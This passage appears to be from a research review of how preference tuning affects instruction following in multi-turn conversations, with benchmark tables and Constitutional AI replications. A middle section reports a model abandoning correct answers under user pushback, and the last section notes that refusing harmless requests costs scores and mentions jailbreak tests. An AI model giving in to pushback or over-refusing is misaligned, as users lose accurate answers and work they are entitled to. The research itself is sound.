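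The number of requirements can't explain that loss. The model may be forgetting earlier requirements, or it may propose a full menu before it knows the budget and then adjust it instead of starting again. Preference tuning on single-turn pairs could plausibly encourage such early answers, because the prompts in those pairs already contain everything the user will provide.

MultiChallenge (2025) uses difficult conversations of around ten turns to test for failures such as forgetting an earlier instruction. An LLM judge grades the final reply against criteria written for that conversation. If a user has ruled out museums early in a discussion of a trip, for example, the judge might only check whether the final itinerary includes one. Length and polish have less room to affect this grade than a score on MT-Bench's 1-to-10 scale. In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025)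 object that tests with a fixed conversation history don't capture how a model's own earlier replies shape what follows. If a tuned model tends to make a mistake in its second reply and then build on it, MultiChallenge would not reveal this.

### TurnWiseEval: the same request with and without a conversation

Graf and colleagues designed TurnWiseEval to separate conversational skill from skill at the task. They started from AlpacaEval, a set of single requests for which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a fixed reference model's. They inserted related messages from a simulated user before each request, making conversations of up to eight user turns. One conversation opens with a question about memorable game-winning plays in sports and ends with the AlpacaEval request, which is to describe, as a sports commentator, the winning play in the final seconds of a championship game.

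The model can answer the final request without the earlier messages. A version of GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies, so every model continues the same conversation. GPT-4.1 then judges pairs of final answers, and three comparisons give three scores.

| Score | The model's answer | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | To the request asked alone | GPT-4's answer to the request asked alone |
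| TurnWiseEval-Absolute | At the end of the conversation | GPT-4's answer to the request asked alone |
| TurnWiseEval-Self | At the end of the conversation | The model's own answer to the request asked alone |

Each score is the percentage of comparisons that the model's answer wins. On TurnWiseEval-Self, 50 means that the conversation made no overall difference.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Absolute | Difference | Self |
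|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 42.2 | 36.8 | −5.4 | 38.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 60.1 | 52.4 | −7.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | −0.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | −1.9 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | +2.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | −1.4 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | −0.9 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | +0.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | −5.0 | 40.2 |
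| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | −1.3 | 47.6 |

Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat GPT-4's answer 60.1 percent of the time when given the request alone and 52.4 percent of the time when given it in a conversation. The request and GPT-4's answer were the same in both cases, so the 7.7-point drop reflects the added conversation, apart from random variation. In the direct comparison, Olmo's conversational answers beat its own single-turn answers 34.0 percent of the time.

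The two measures sometimes disagree. GPT-5 Nano's Absolute score did not fall, but the model won only 41.1 percent of the time against itself. Graf and colleagues explain that the Absolute score mostly reflects general chat ability when a model is much stronger or weaker than the reference. GPT-4.1 beats the older GPT-4 in more than 80 percent of comparisons either way, so a slightly worse answer usually still wins.

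The Self score detects smaller differences, but it counts wins without correcting for answer length, as the other two scores do. If a model writes shorter answers late in a conversation, a judge biased toward long answers may prefer the single-turn versions even when both follow the request equally well. A win rate also doesn't show how much better the winning answers were. Olmo's 34.0 percent is good evidence that the conversation made its answers worse in the judge's view, but weak evidence of how much a user would notice.

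For studies of preference tuning, the useful step is to run the test before and after. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Request alone | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60 | 58 |
| After tuning on dataset A | 54 | 52 |
| After tuning on dataset B | 60 | 52 |

Both datasets lowered the conversational score by six points. Dataset A made the model worse at the requests in general, while dataset B worsened only its answers in conversation. The Self score alone might not show the damage from dataset A, because it compares two answers from the tuned model, and both have become worse.

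TurnWiseEval measures whether earlier conversation makes an answer better or worse. Its final request stands alone, so it doesn't test whether a model remembers a rule from the first turn. Graf and colleagues ran each evaluation once, so differences of a point or two mean little. To check whether GPT-4's replies in the earlier turns affected the results, they replaced them with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scores of six versions of Olmo 3 7B moved by at most two points, and their ranking barely changed.

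### Four tests with longer conversations

Recent benchmarks use longer conversations and stricter criteria. In EvolIF, from Jia and colleagues, a simulated user keeps changing both the topic and the constraints. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) takes constraints from real chats and tracks them over 50 turns. Hy-MultiTurn, from Ye and colleagues, tests long conversations in Chinese, and ComplexIF, from Xu and colleagues, combines several constraints set at different points in the conversation.

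| Benchmark | What it tests | How it scores | Best result in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolIF | Constraints that the user adds, changes or removes while switching topics | Programs for nine groups of constraints, an LLM judge for three | GPT-5 met every constraint in 66.4% of turns, averaged over conversations |
| SEQUOR | Constraints that stay, accumulate or replace one another over 50 turns | An LLM judge checks each active constraint at each turn | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed above 70% in the mixed setting but ended below 60% when constraints accumulated |
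| Hy-MultiTurn | Memory, revised details, distant references and withholding action over 12 to 76 turns | A program for one of six categories, LLM judges for the rest | GPT-5.5 met every requirement in 41.1% of responses |
| ComplexIF | Format constraints and, separately, instructions about things like tone or audience | Programs for format, mainly LLM judges for the rest | Gemini 3.1 Pro met every constraint in 48.4% of program-checked tasks |

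Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show what the best current systems can do. Scores in different rows aren't comparable because the tasks and criteria differ.

The benchmarks give conflicting results on whether a longer conversation by itself lowers accuracy. In SEQUOR, average accuracy fell by 26 percent between the first and last turns even when the model had only one constraint to follow. It fell by 38 percent when the user gave three constraints at the start and by 63 percent when the user added them one at a time. But when a new constraint replaced an old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. This suggests that models can still follow a new instruction after 40 turns but follow older ones less reliably.

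Xu and colleagues found no detectable effect of conversation length between four and ten turns in ComplexIF, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. The shorter range may explain why this result differs from SEQUOR's. Another possible reason is that ComplexIF supplies earlier replies written by a strong model, whereas in SEQUOR the tested model writes every reply and may repeat its own mistakes. Some of the decline in SEQUOR may also have occurred because Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest part of any conversation that exceeded a model's input limit, and that part could include the constraint itself. Those cuts can't explain the whole decline, because accuracy fell by 27 percent in the mixed setting, where every active constraint appeared within the previous 15 turns.

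Xu and colleagues blame the number of constraints rather than length. Most models' pass rate with three constraints was about a third of their rate with one, whether the one-constraint rate was 16 or 41 percent. Chance alone predicts a steep fall, since a model that met each constraint independently 41 percent of the time would meet all three only 7 percent of the time. The models did better than that, as a third of 41 percent is about 14 percent. One reason may be that Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, which removed some of the hardest combinations.

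How strictly a test scores answers also affects how to interpret a drop in scores. SEQUOR's judge accepted 88.3 percent of answers written to satisfy a constraint and rejected 98.8 percent of answers written to break one. A model that always complied would therefore score about 88 percent with one constraint, and about 69 percent with three if the judge's errors were independent. The judge may have been right to reject some of the answers meant to comply, since people checked only a subset. If the judge's error rate stays constant over a conversation, it lowers the scores but doesn't cause them to decline from turn to turn.

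In EvolIF, a conversation ends when the model fails three turns in a row, and any success resets the count. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every constraint in 14.1 of them, or 73 percent. The headline figure is 66.4 percent because it gives each conversation equal weight. For example, if a model succeeds in 16 of 20 turns in one conversation and 1 of 4 in another, it succeeds in 71 percent of all turns, but the average of the two conversations' success rates is about 53 percent. A weaker model's conversations also end before as many constraints have built up. If preference tuning made a model fail sooner, it would face fewer turns with many constraints, so the share of successful turns could understate the loss. The number of successful turns would be a better measure.

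Hy-MultiTurn tests how a model handles details that users mention in passing. In one task, the user says early on that the couch is covered in cat hair and, more than 40 turns later, asks for easy flowers to keep at home. Lilies are toxic to cats, so an answer that recommends them scores zero, however good its other suggestions are. Another category tests whether a model refrains from acting. One dialogue includes formal conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine, and the user then presses for a quarantine plan when none of them has been met. Training that rewards caution could help a model in this category while hurting it in others, which an overall average would hide.

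Ye and colleagues chose 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates, partly for their difficulty and for how well they distinguished between models, so GPT-5.5's 41.1 percent isn't an estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary conversation.

ComplexIF's other set of tasks uses judges to score how well models follow instructions about things like tone and audience. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but it had also written the conversations and the criteria, supplied the answers that showed the tasks were solvable, and served as one of the three judges. Xu and colleagues found that changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly affected the ranking. The choice of judge therefore seems to matter less for rankings than the choice of tasks.

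### What a stable IFEval score can hide

A model can keep its IFEval score while getting worse at things that IFEval doesn't test. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven chat models further on general data mixed with legal or medical data, and tested them for losses on 28 benchmarks. They used SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. The largest losses came from SFT, which is not preference tuning.

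This table gives average changes for the Gemma and Llama models after SFT on the legal mixture. Each figure is a percentage of the original score, so a fall from 80 to 72 counts as −10 percent.

| Models | Instruction following | Multi-turn consistency | Coverage of key points | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −2.9 | −10.2 | −18.5 | −39.3 |
| Llama | −13.5 | −16.6 | −14.1 | −35.8 |

The instruction-following score combines IFEval with FollowBench, another single-turn test. Gemma's score fell only slightly, so a developer who checked only this score would have missed a much larger fall in multi-turn consistency. Llama's score fell enough that a developer would have clearly noticed a problem.

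The multi-turn figure is less certain than the single-turn one. It comes from 235 conversations, 80 of them from MT-Bench, and depends on an LLM judge. Thede and colleagues found that multi-turn scores tended to vary with verbosity and formatting. Gemma's answers became much shorter, so the judge may have given some of them lower scores for brevity or missing detail even though they followed the earlier instructions.

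Thede and colleagues give an example that measures instruction following with IFEval alone. After further training on legal data, a Qwen model with about 80 billion parameters scored 0.7 percent higher on IFEval and 0.4 percent higher on a hard knowledge test, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4 percent. They don't name the training method, so the example isn't evidence about preference tuning in particular.

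When Thede and colleagues matched the amount of data, the share of specialist examples and the main training settings, the average loss across all abilities was 12.7 percent after SFT and under 3 percent after DPO. Some models still lost about 9 percent of their multilingual performance after DPO, so a preference-tuned model can have this kind of loss too. Multi-IF would be more likely than IFEval to reveal it.

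The choice of test should follow from the loss that an experimenter suspects.

| Test | Turns | Scoring | What a drop after tuning would mean | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1 | Program | The model breaks more explicit constraints | Poor content, and any problem that appears only in conversation |
| Multi-IF | 3 | Program | The model meets fewer constraints as they accumulate | Whether added turns or added constraints caused the drop |
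| MultiChallenge | About 10 | LLM judge with criteria for each conversation | The model makes worse use of earlier messages | Mistakes that grow out of the model's own earlier replies |
| Laban and colleagues' split tasks | Several | Result compared with the full task in one message | The model is worse at assembling a task from pieces, if its single-message score holds | Whether it keeps to a standing rule after the task is complete |
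| TurnWiseEval | Up to 8 | LLM judge, with a single-turn answer for comparison | Conversation disturbs the model's answers more, if its single-turn score holds | Forgotten constraints, since the last request stands alone |
| EvolIF | No fixed number | Mostly programs | The model breaks constraints sooner or recovers less often | Failures in later turns that the model never reaches |
| SEQUOR | 50 | LLM judge for each constraint | The model's hold on standing constraints weakens | Whether the answers are correct or useful |
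| Hy-MultiTurn | 12 to 76 | Program or LLM judge, by category | The model loses track of details, revisions or conditions | Problems specific to languages other than Chinese |
| ComplexIF | 4 to 10 for format constraints, 1 to 10 for the rest | Programs and LLM judges | The final reply meets fewer constraints at once | Mistakes the model would have made in earlier replies |

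## Results with general-purpose synthetic preference data

Researchers have published scores for several open models before and after preference tuning on general-purpose pairs whose answers and labels came from AI models. IFEval scores rose or stayed about the same. The clearest loss was in two-turn conversations, where one model became much more likely to abandon a correct answer.

### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

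*UltraFeedback* contains about 64,000 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then rated the four answers together, scoring each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. On a sample of 400 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with a single human annotator 60 percent of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other about 56 percent of the time. The dataset has no deliberately added safety conversations, so its effects mostly reflect general-purpose data.

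The first capability test of this data used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. A 13-billion-parameter chat model, UltraLM, learned from a reward model trained on *UltraFeedback* and some human comparisons. Its average over 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 63.3 to 64.3. Its score fell on only one test, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 1.5 points.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, turned the ratings into DPO pairs. They used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen answer and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. They picked at random instead of always using the worst answer because they wanted varied pairs whose answers were harder to tell apart. They started with Mistral 7B, a pretrained model, and ran SFT on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table compares one pass of DPO with the alternatives.

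| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

DPO raised the SFT model's MT-Bench score by 0.36, which is about the smallest change detectable with its 80 questions, even when the two models' scores are strongly correlated. The AlpacaEval gain is well within the margin of error. The released Zephyr model, trained with three passes of DPO, scored higher, with 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6 percent on AlpacaEval. The judge, GPT-4, had also rated the training answers, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it may be biased.

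A hand-picked MT-Bench conversation illustrates the improvement. A startup invests \$8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model gave the two-year total as \$16,000, while the DPO model correctly gave \$12,000. When the user asked about a third year on the same pattern, the DPO model correctly halved the amount to \$2,000 but gave the three-year total as \$12,000 instead of \$14,000.

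Tunstall and colleagues also credit DPO with improving academic performance, because Zephyr beat other 7-billion-parameter chat models on four benchmarks. They don't report these scores for Zephyr's SFT version, so the advantage could come from its base model, Mistral 7B, or from SFT. One of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA, also supplied some of *UltraFeedback*'s prompts. Feuer and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared SOS-Bench results before and after DPO on the same dataset. They found small losses of knowledge.

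### The preference stage in three open models

The effect of preference tuning is easier to isolate in later open models, because their developers release a version from each training stage. Geng and colleagues tested two models from the Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, before and after DPO. To build Tülu 3's preference pairs, strong models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one, and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. OLMo 2's developers made its pairs in nearly the same way. Graf and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the newer Olmo 3 7B, using only single-turn pairs.

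| Test | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.3 → 80.4 | 66.5 → 72.3 | 81.3 → 82.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 12.2 → 32.8 | – | 23.9 → 42.8 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 76.0 → 84.2 | 73.5 → 83.1 | – |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 31.2 → 42.6 | 25.3 → 30.3 | – |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 → 56.1 | 48.6 → 56.0 | – |
| MMLU, knowledge | 66.1 → 69.8 | 61.4 → 61.9 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
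| DROP, reasoning over a passage | 61.2 → 62.5 | 59.6 → 60.2 | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 69.2 → 69.2 | 49.3 → 50.9 | – |
| PopQA, factual recall | 29.6 → 30.3 | 23.6 → 23.5 | – |
| HumanEval, short programs | 86.2 → 84.7 | 70.0 → 70.7 | – |
| HumanEval+, the same with stricter checks | 79.8 → 80.8 | 63.8 → 66.2 | – |

(A dash means that the comparison here has no score for that test. AlpacaEval scores are comparable only within a column.)

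Scores for judged chat quality, mathematics and truthfulness rose substantially wherever they were reported. Instruction following rose by 9.1 points in Tülu 3 and 5.8 in OLMo 2, but by only 1.3 in Olmo 3, which is too little to count as a gain on 541 prompts. Reading, general reasoning and factual recall changed little.

Only two scores fell. OLMo 2 lost 0.1 points on PopQA, and Tülu 3 lost 1.5 points on HumanEval, or two to three of the benchmark's 164 problems. Tülu 3's score rose slightly on HumanEval+, which checks answers more strictly, so it probably didn't become worse at programming.

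These results are very different from those of Kim and colleagues, whose Llama model lost almost ten IFEval points after DPO on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. The newer pairs contain much better answers, but the starting models also differ. Kim and colleagues trained finished chat models, which had more instruction-following ability to lose, whereas the models in the table had only been through SFT. Developers also tend to release the recipe that did best in their own tests. The table therefore shows that preference tuning can improve instruction following without a broad loss of ability, but not that every set of general-purpose pairs will do so.

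### Learning from the difference between two answers

Geng and colleagues explain DPO's gains from weak answers with the delta learning hypothesis, where the delta is the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. In every useful pair, the chosen answer $y_w$ must be better than the rejected answer $y_l$, so $\mu(x,y_w)>\mu(x,y_l)$, where $\mu(x,y)$ is the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that some pairs that meet this condition can improve a model even though the chosen answer is no better than the model's own. Imitating that answer would not improve the model and could make it worse.

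In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts. The larger model was then trained on these answers in three ways. Its own answers were no better than what it could already produce, because it had written them itself.

| Training of the larger model | IFEval | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 76.3 | 62.7 |
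| DPO, its own answers preferred to the smaller model's | 80.0 | 64.3 |
| DPO, the smaller model's answers preferred to its own | 78.6 | 63.2 |

The average score rose when training favoured the larger model's answers and fell when the preference was reversed. This suggests that the direction of the difference matters, but the changes were small. Even the reversed pairs did not lower the IFEval score, so the experiment is weaker evidence about instruction following than about general ability.

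In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues used the Tülu 3 prompts and SFT model, but replaced all the original answers with chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They assumed the larger model's answer was better instead of having a judge label the pairs. The average over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official Tülu 3 data. The IFEval score also rose, but was 1.8 points lower than with the official data. When GPT-4o judged the new pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5 percent of the time, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9.

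Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, used here as a simple yes-or-no classifier. The classifier's accuracy depends on the angle between its parameter vector and the correct one. The cosine of this angle is 1 for a perfect classifier and lower for a less accurate one.

Suppose the correct vector is (1, 0, 0) and the student's is (0.8, 0, 0.6), so the student's cosine with the correct vector is 0.80. A weak teacher has the vector (0.5, 0.87, 0), with a cosine of 0.5, and a weaker one has (0.3, 0.95, 0), with a cosine of 0.3. If the student imitates the better teacher by adding its vector, it reaches (1.3, 0.87, 0.6) and its cosine falls to 0.78. If it instead adds the better teacher's vector minus the weaker one's, which is (0.2, −0.08, 0), it reaches (1.0, −0.08, 0.6) and its cosine rises to 0.86.

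In this invented example, the two teachers make almost the same mistake, shown in the second number, so subtraction nearly cancels it. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would remain in the difference. A short move would still help the student, but a long one would make it worse. The proof therefore limits how long training can run. It also requires that the teachers' mistakes don't strongly reinforce the student's own. This condition is likely to hold when the vectors have many entries.

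A language model is much more complicated, but the same reasoning suggests why a small model's answers can be useful as rejected ones. If the larger of two models drops fewer constraints, the difference between their answers favours keeping constraints. That difference also includes every other way the two models behave differently, wanted or not.

### Giving up correct answers under pressure

Olmo 3 picked up one unwanted difference of this kind. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference dataset that builds on delta learning and adds multi-turn pairs and adjustments to encourage concise answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how this dataset affected the 7-billion-parameter model's response to pushback. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the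 model answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." They counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

The SFT model did so in 12 percent of cases. This rose to 32 percent after DPO, and later reinforcement learning did not bring it back down.

About half of the dataset's 260,000 pairs have a chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected answer from Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 selected the better and worse answers from among those written by 23 models. Only 10,000 pairs are multi-turn. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate of abandoned answers to 35 percent, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone raised it less than half as much as training on the full dataset did. When Blank and colleagues reversed the Qwen pairs, so that the small model's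 answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

Qwen3-32B abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO apparently transferred this difference to the trained model. To check, Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model on answers from different pairs of teachers. They compared each result with $\ln(s_w/s_l)$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the rates at which the teachers that produced the chosen and rejected answers abandon correct answers. This log ratio accounted for 76 percent of the variation among the trained models.

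The pairs themselves show little sign of the problem. A search found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and in each of those, both answers accepted the correction. Blank and colleagues also used a method for finding the pairs responsible for a behaviour, but the rate stayed about the same after they removed 60,000 of the pairs it flagged. The cause therefore seems to be a slight tendency spread across many ordinary answers, which a developer reading through the dataset would probably miss.

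Giving in to a user's pushback differs slightly from failing to follow instructions. If a user says "Correct yourself immediately," a model that changes a correct answer has obeyed in a narrow sense. But "Are you sure?" doesn't ask for a different answer, and a user who asked a factual question presumably still wants the right one. A single-turn test like IFEval can't detect whether a model gives in this way.

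General-purpose pairs don't always have this effect. The official Tülu 3 model gave in slightly less often after DPO than before it. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in Tülu 3's preference data with answers from the two Qwen3 models, the resulting model gave in more than twice as often as the SFT version. The choice of teachers therefore mattered more than the use of DPO on general-purpose prompts. However, the test asked for short answers without explanations, and a model that could give its reasons might give in less often.

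### Adding conversations to the preference data

Training on single-turn preference pairs did not make Olmo 3 worse at handling multi-turn conversations. TurnWiseEval compares a model's answers to the same request with and without earlier messages. The SFT model's conversational answers beat its single-turn answers 30.1 percent of the time, and this rose to 35.0 percent after DPO on single-turn pairs alone. That is still well below 50 percent, so Graf and colleagues tested whether multi-turn training data could help.

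Most of this data came from a method called TurnWiseData. It starts with a real request, such as one for a packing list for a week in Norway, and GPT-4.1 writes related or reworded requests to go before it. These are written separately, so the method doesn't need a simulated user to react to the replies. The original request comes last, and a stronger and a weaker model each answer it to form a preference pair. The two models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, or Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Some versions of the data also included self-talk, in which a language model plays the user and reacts to earlier answers.

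| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Request alone | In conversation | Against its own single-turn answers | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT model | 23.9 | 10.0 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| More SFT, 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations | 25.1 | 24.1 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| More SFT, 10,000 with self-talk included | 25.6 | 20.7 | 41.9 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| More SFT, 20,000 with self-talk included | 24.8 | 22.2 | 42.7 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
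| DPO, single-turn pairs only | 42.8 | 37.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO, plus 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations | 43.8 | 39.1 | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO, plus 10,000 with self-talk included | 44.9 | 38.7 | 40.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| DPO, plus 20,000 with self-talk included | 44.7 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Adding 20,000 conversations to the DPO data raised the win rate against the model's own single-turn answers from 35.0 to 44.2 percent, while IFEval and MMLU scores barely changed. SFT on similar conversations raised the win rate by similar amounts but lowered IFEval by 4.6 to 8.5 points and MMLU by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

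Graf and colleagues conjecture that SFT depends more than DPO on how good the generating model is. This fits the delta learning results, but Graf and colleagues didn't test it here. GPT-4.1, which wrote some of the SFT answers, is much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model, so poor answers are not an obvious explanation.

The training set-up may also explain the difference. The SFT runs took a model that had finished its SFT stage and trained it further on the new conversations. In the DPO runs, the same kind of data was only a small part of a much larger preference dataset, and the other pairs may have preserved abilities that the SFT runs weakened. A fairer comparison would also mix the conversations into the full SFT dataset.

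When Graf and colleagues cut 10,000 conversations to a single user turn each, SFT still lowered IFEval to 73.0 and MMLU to 59.7, so the number of turns did not cause the SFT losses.

The same cut also helps separate the benefit of conversations from the benefit of extra chat data. With DPO, the shortened data raised the score on requests alone from 42.8 to 50.1, but the score in conversation only from 37.4 to 38.6. Single-turn pairs can therefore improve single-turn answers much more than conversational ones, which widens the gap without making the conversational answers worse. The shortened data also raised the win rate against the model's own answers to 38.9 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for the full conversations. Part of that gain therefore came from extra chat data, and a two-point difference between single runs is weak evidence that the conversations themselves added the rest.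 The evidence for conversations is stronger in the experiment that used 20,000 of them, but that experiment had no shortened version for comparison.

### Pairs with several constraints

Better scores on TurnWiseEval don't show that a model keeps to earlier rules. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on conversations with several standing constraints and found that ordinary preference pairs can partly reward breaking some of them. Suppose a prompt has six constraints, A to F. One answer meets A, B, C and D, and the other meets D, E and F. The first becomes the chosen answer because it meets more constraints, but it breaks E and F, which the rejected answer meets.

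Reverse preference optimisation (RPO) changes the prompt to fit the chosen answer. If constraint E asked for under 200 words and the chosen answer ran over, RPO changes E to ask for at least 200 words. After RPO does the same for F, the chosen answer meets all six constraints and the rejected one meets only D, so the pair differs on five constraints, all in favour of the chosen answer.

The RPO loss for one pair is

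$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta M-\gamma g)$$

Here, $M$ is the DPO reward margin calculated with the edited prompt, and $g$ is the number of constraints on which the two answers differ. With $\gamma$ set to 0.05, reaching the same loss takes a larger margin when the answers differ on more constraints.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the conversations of up to five turns and checked each constraint. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote five answers for each turn. In a sample of ordinary pairs made from such answers, the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one on every constraint only 63 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues compared DPO and RPO on SysBench, which tests whether a model follows a developer's standing instructions over five turns, and on the English and Chinese parts of Multi-IF. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including tests of other abilities.

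| Test | Before | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SysBench, average | 52.1 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Multi-IF, average | 66.6 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Multi-IF, third turn only | 58.0 | 58.5 | 60.6 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 87.5 | 84.3 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval, code | 68.3 | 67.1 | 68.2 |
| AlignBench, general chat in Chinese | 5.34 | 5.18 | 5.31 |

RPO beat DPO by 4.6 points on SysBench and 2.5 on Multi-IF. DPO added more than ten points on SysBench, which closely resembles the training conversations, but almost nothing on Multi-IF. DPO apparently trained the model to keep following standing instructions like those in its training data, with little benefit for other constraints.

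RPO's main run used 20,000 pairs and DPO's used 5,000, but this difference doesn't fully explain RPO's advantage. With 5,000 pairs each, the RPO model met every constraint in 70.9 percent of SysBench answers, compared with 66.7 percent for the DPO model. Raising DPO's total to 20,000 pairs barely changed its result.

The largest side effect was DPO's loss of 3.2 points in mathematics, which RPO avoided. DPO's loss in code was only two HumanEval problems. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, neither method reduced the mathematics score, but both reduced the code score by 1.8 points, or three problems. DPO also lowered that model's general chat score from 6.15 to 5.92, while RPO raised it to 6.23. Conflicting pairs may therefore have caused some of DPO's side effects, but the comparison can't establish this because RPO changed the prompts, the loss function and the number of pairs at the same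 time.

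## Results with safety and value preference data

Two small replications of Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* method had conflicting results on MT-Bench. One found no significant loss after training on safety pairs, while the other found a clear loss, mostly in the second turn. Later experiments with safety data have also had mixed results, partly because a model that refuses harmless requests can lose points on tasks it can still do.

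### Two replications of Constitutional AI

For *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), Hugging Face researchers had Mistral 7B Instruct answer about 42,600 prompts from HH-RLHF, many of them attempts to provoke harmful answers. The model then criticised each answer according to one of Anthropic's published principles and rewrote it. For example, when a prompt asked how to steal a phone from a shop, the first answer suggested methods and the revised answer explained that theft is wrong. The researchers used half of the prompts for SFT on the revised answers. They turned the other half into preference pairs, with the revised answer as the chosen one and the first answer as the rejected one, so no judge had to compare them.

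The model they trained was the pretrained Mistral 7B. They ran SFT on UltraChat, a large set of ordinary conversations, and mixed in different amounts of the safety data. With UltraChat alone the model scored about 6.25 on MT-Bench, and with 15 percent of the safety data it scored about 6.38. The score kept rising as they added more. (The post puts 15 percent at about 32,000 examples, but the SFT half has only 21,300, so the true number is probably 3,200.)

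A gain of 0.13 is far too small to detect with 80 questions. Hugging Face also suspects that the gain had little to do with safety. Mistral 7B Instruct was already a strong chat model, and the new model may have become more helpful by imitating its answers.

After DPO, the MT-Bench scores varied more, but Hugging Face found no evidence of a significant loss. DPO also made little visible difference to safety. On ten harmful prompts, the baseline avoided a harmful answer five times, while the model trained on revised answers avoided one all ten times, both before and after DPO. With a jailbreak, a text designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, the baseline avoided a harmful answer only once and the revised-answer model five times, again with or without DPO. SFT may have left little for the model to learn from the preference pairs, which would also limit the harm they could do.

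The researchers also made a sarcastic version of the data, modelled on xAI's Grok assistant. With this data, DPO did help against the jailbreak, raising safe answers from seven to nine. But the resulting model was too snarky, and they recommended the version without DPO.

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) ran SFT on Llama 3-8B with Alpaca-GPT4, a set of ordinary instructions with answers, to produce the baseline. This model then answered harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, criticised its answers and revised them, and Zhang trained it on 10,000 of these revisions. To create preference data, the newly trained model answered each harmful prompt twice, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer. Zhang then ran DPO on about 5,000 of these pairs to produce the final model.

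| Measure | Baseline | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |
| Successful attacks on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests | 71% | 42% |

The first-turn change is well within the noise expected from 80 questions, but the one-point drop in the second turn is probably real for this model. Zhang trained only one final model, so another run might give a different figure.

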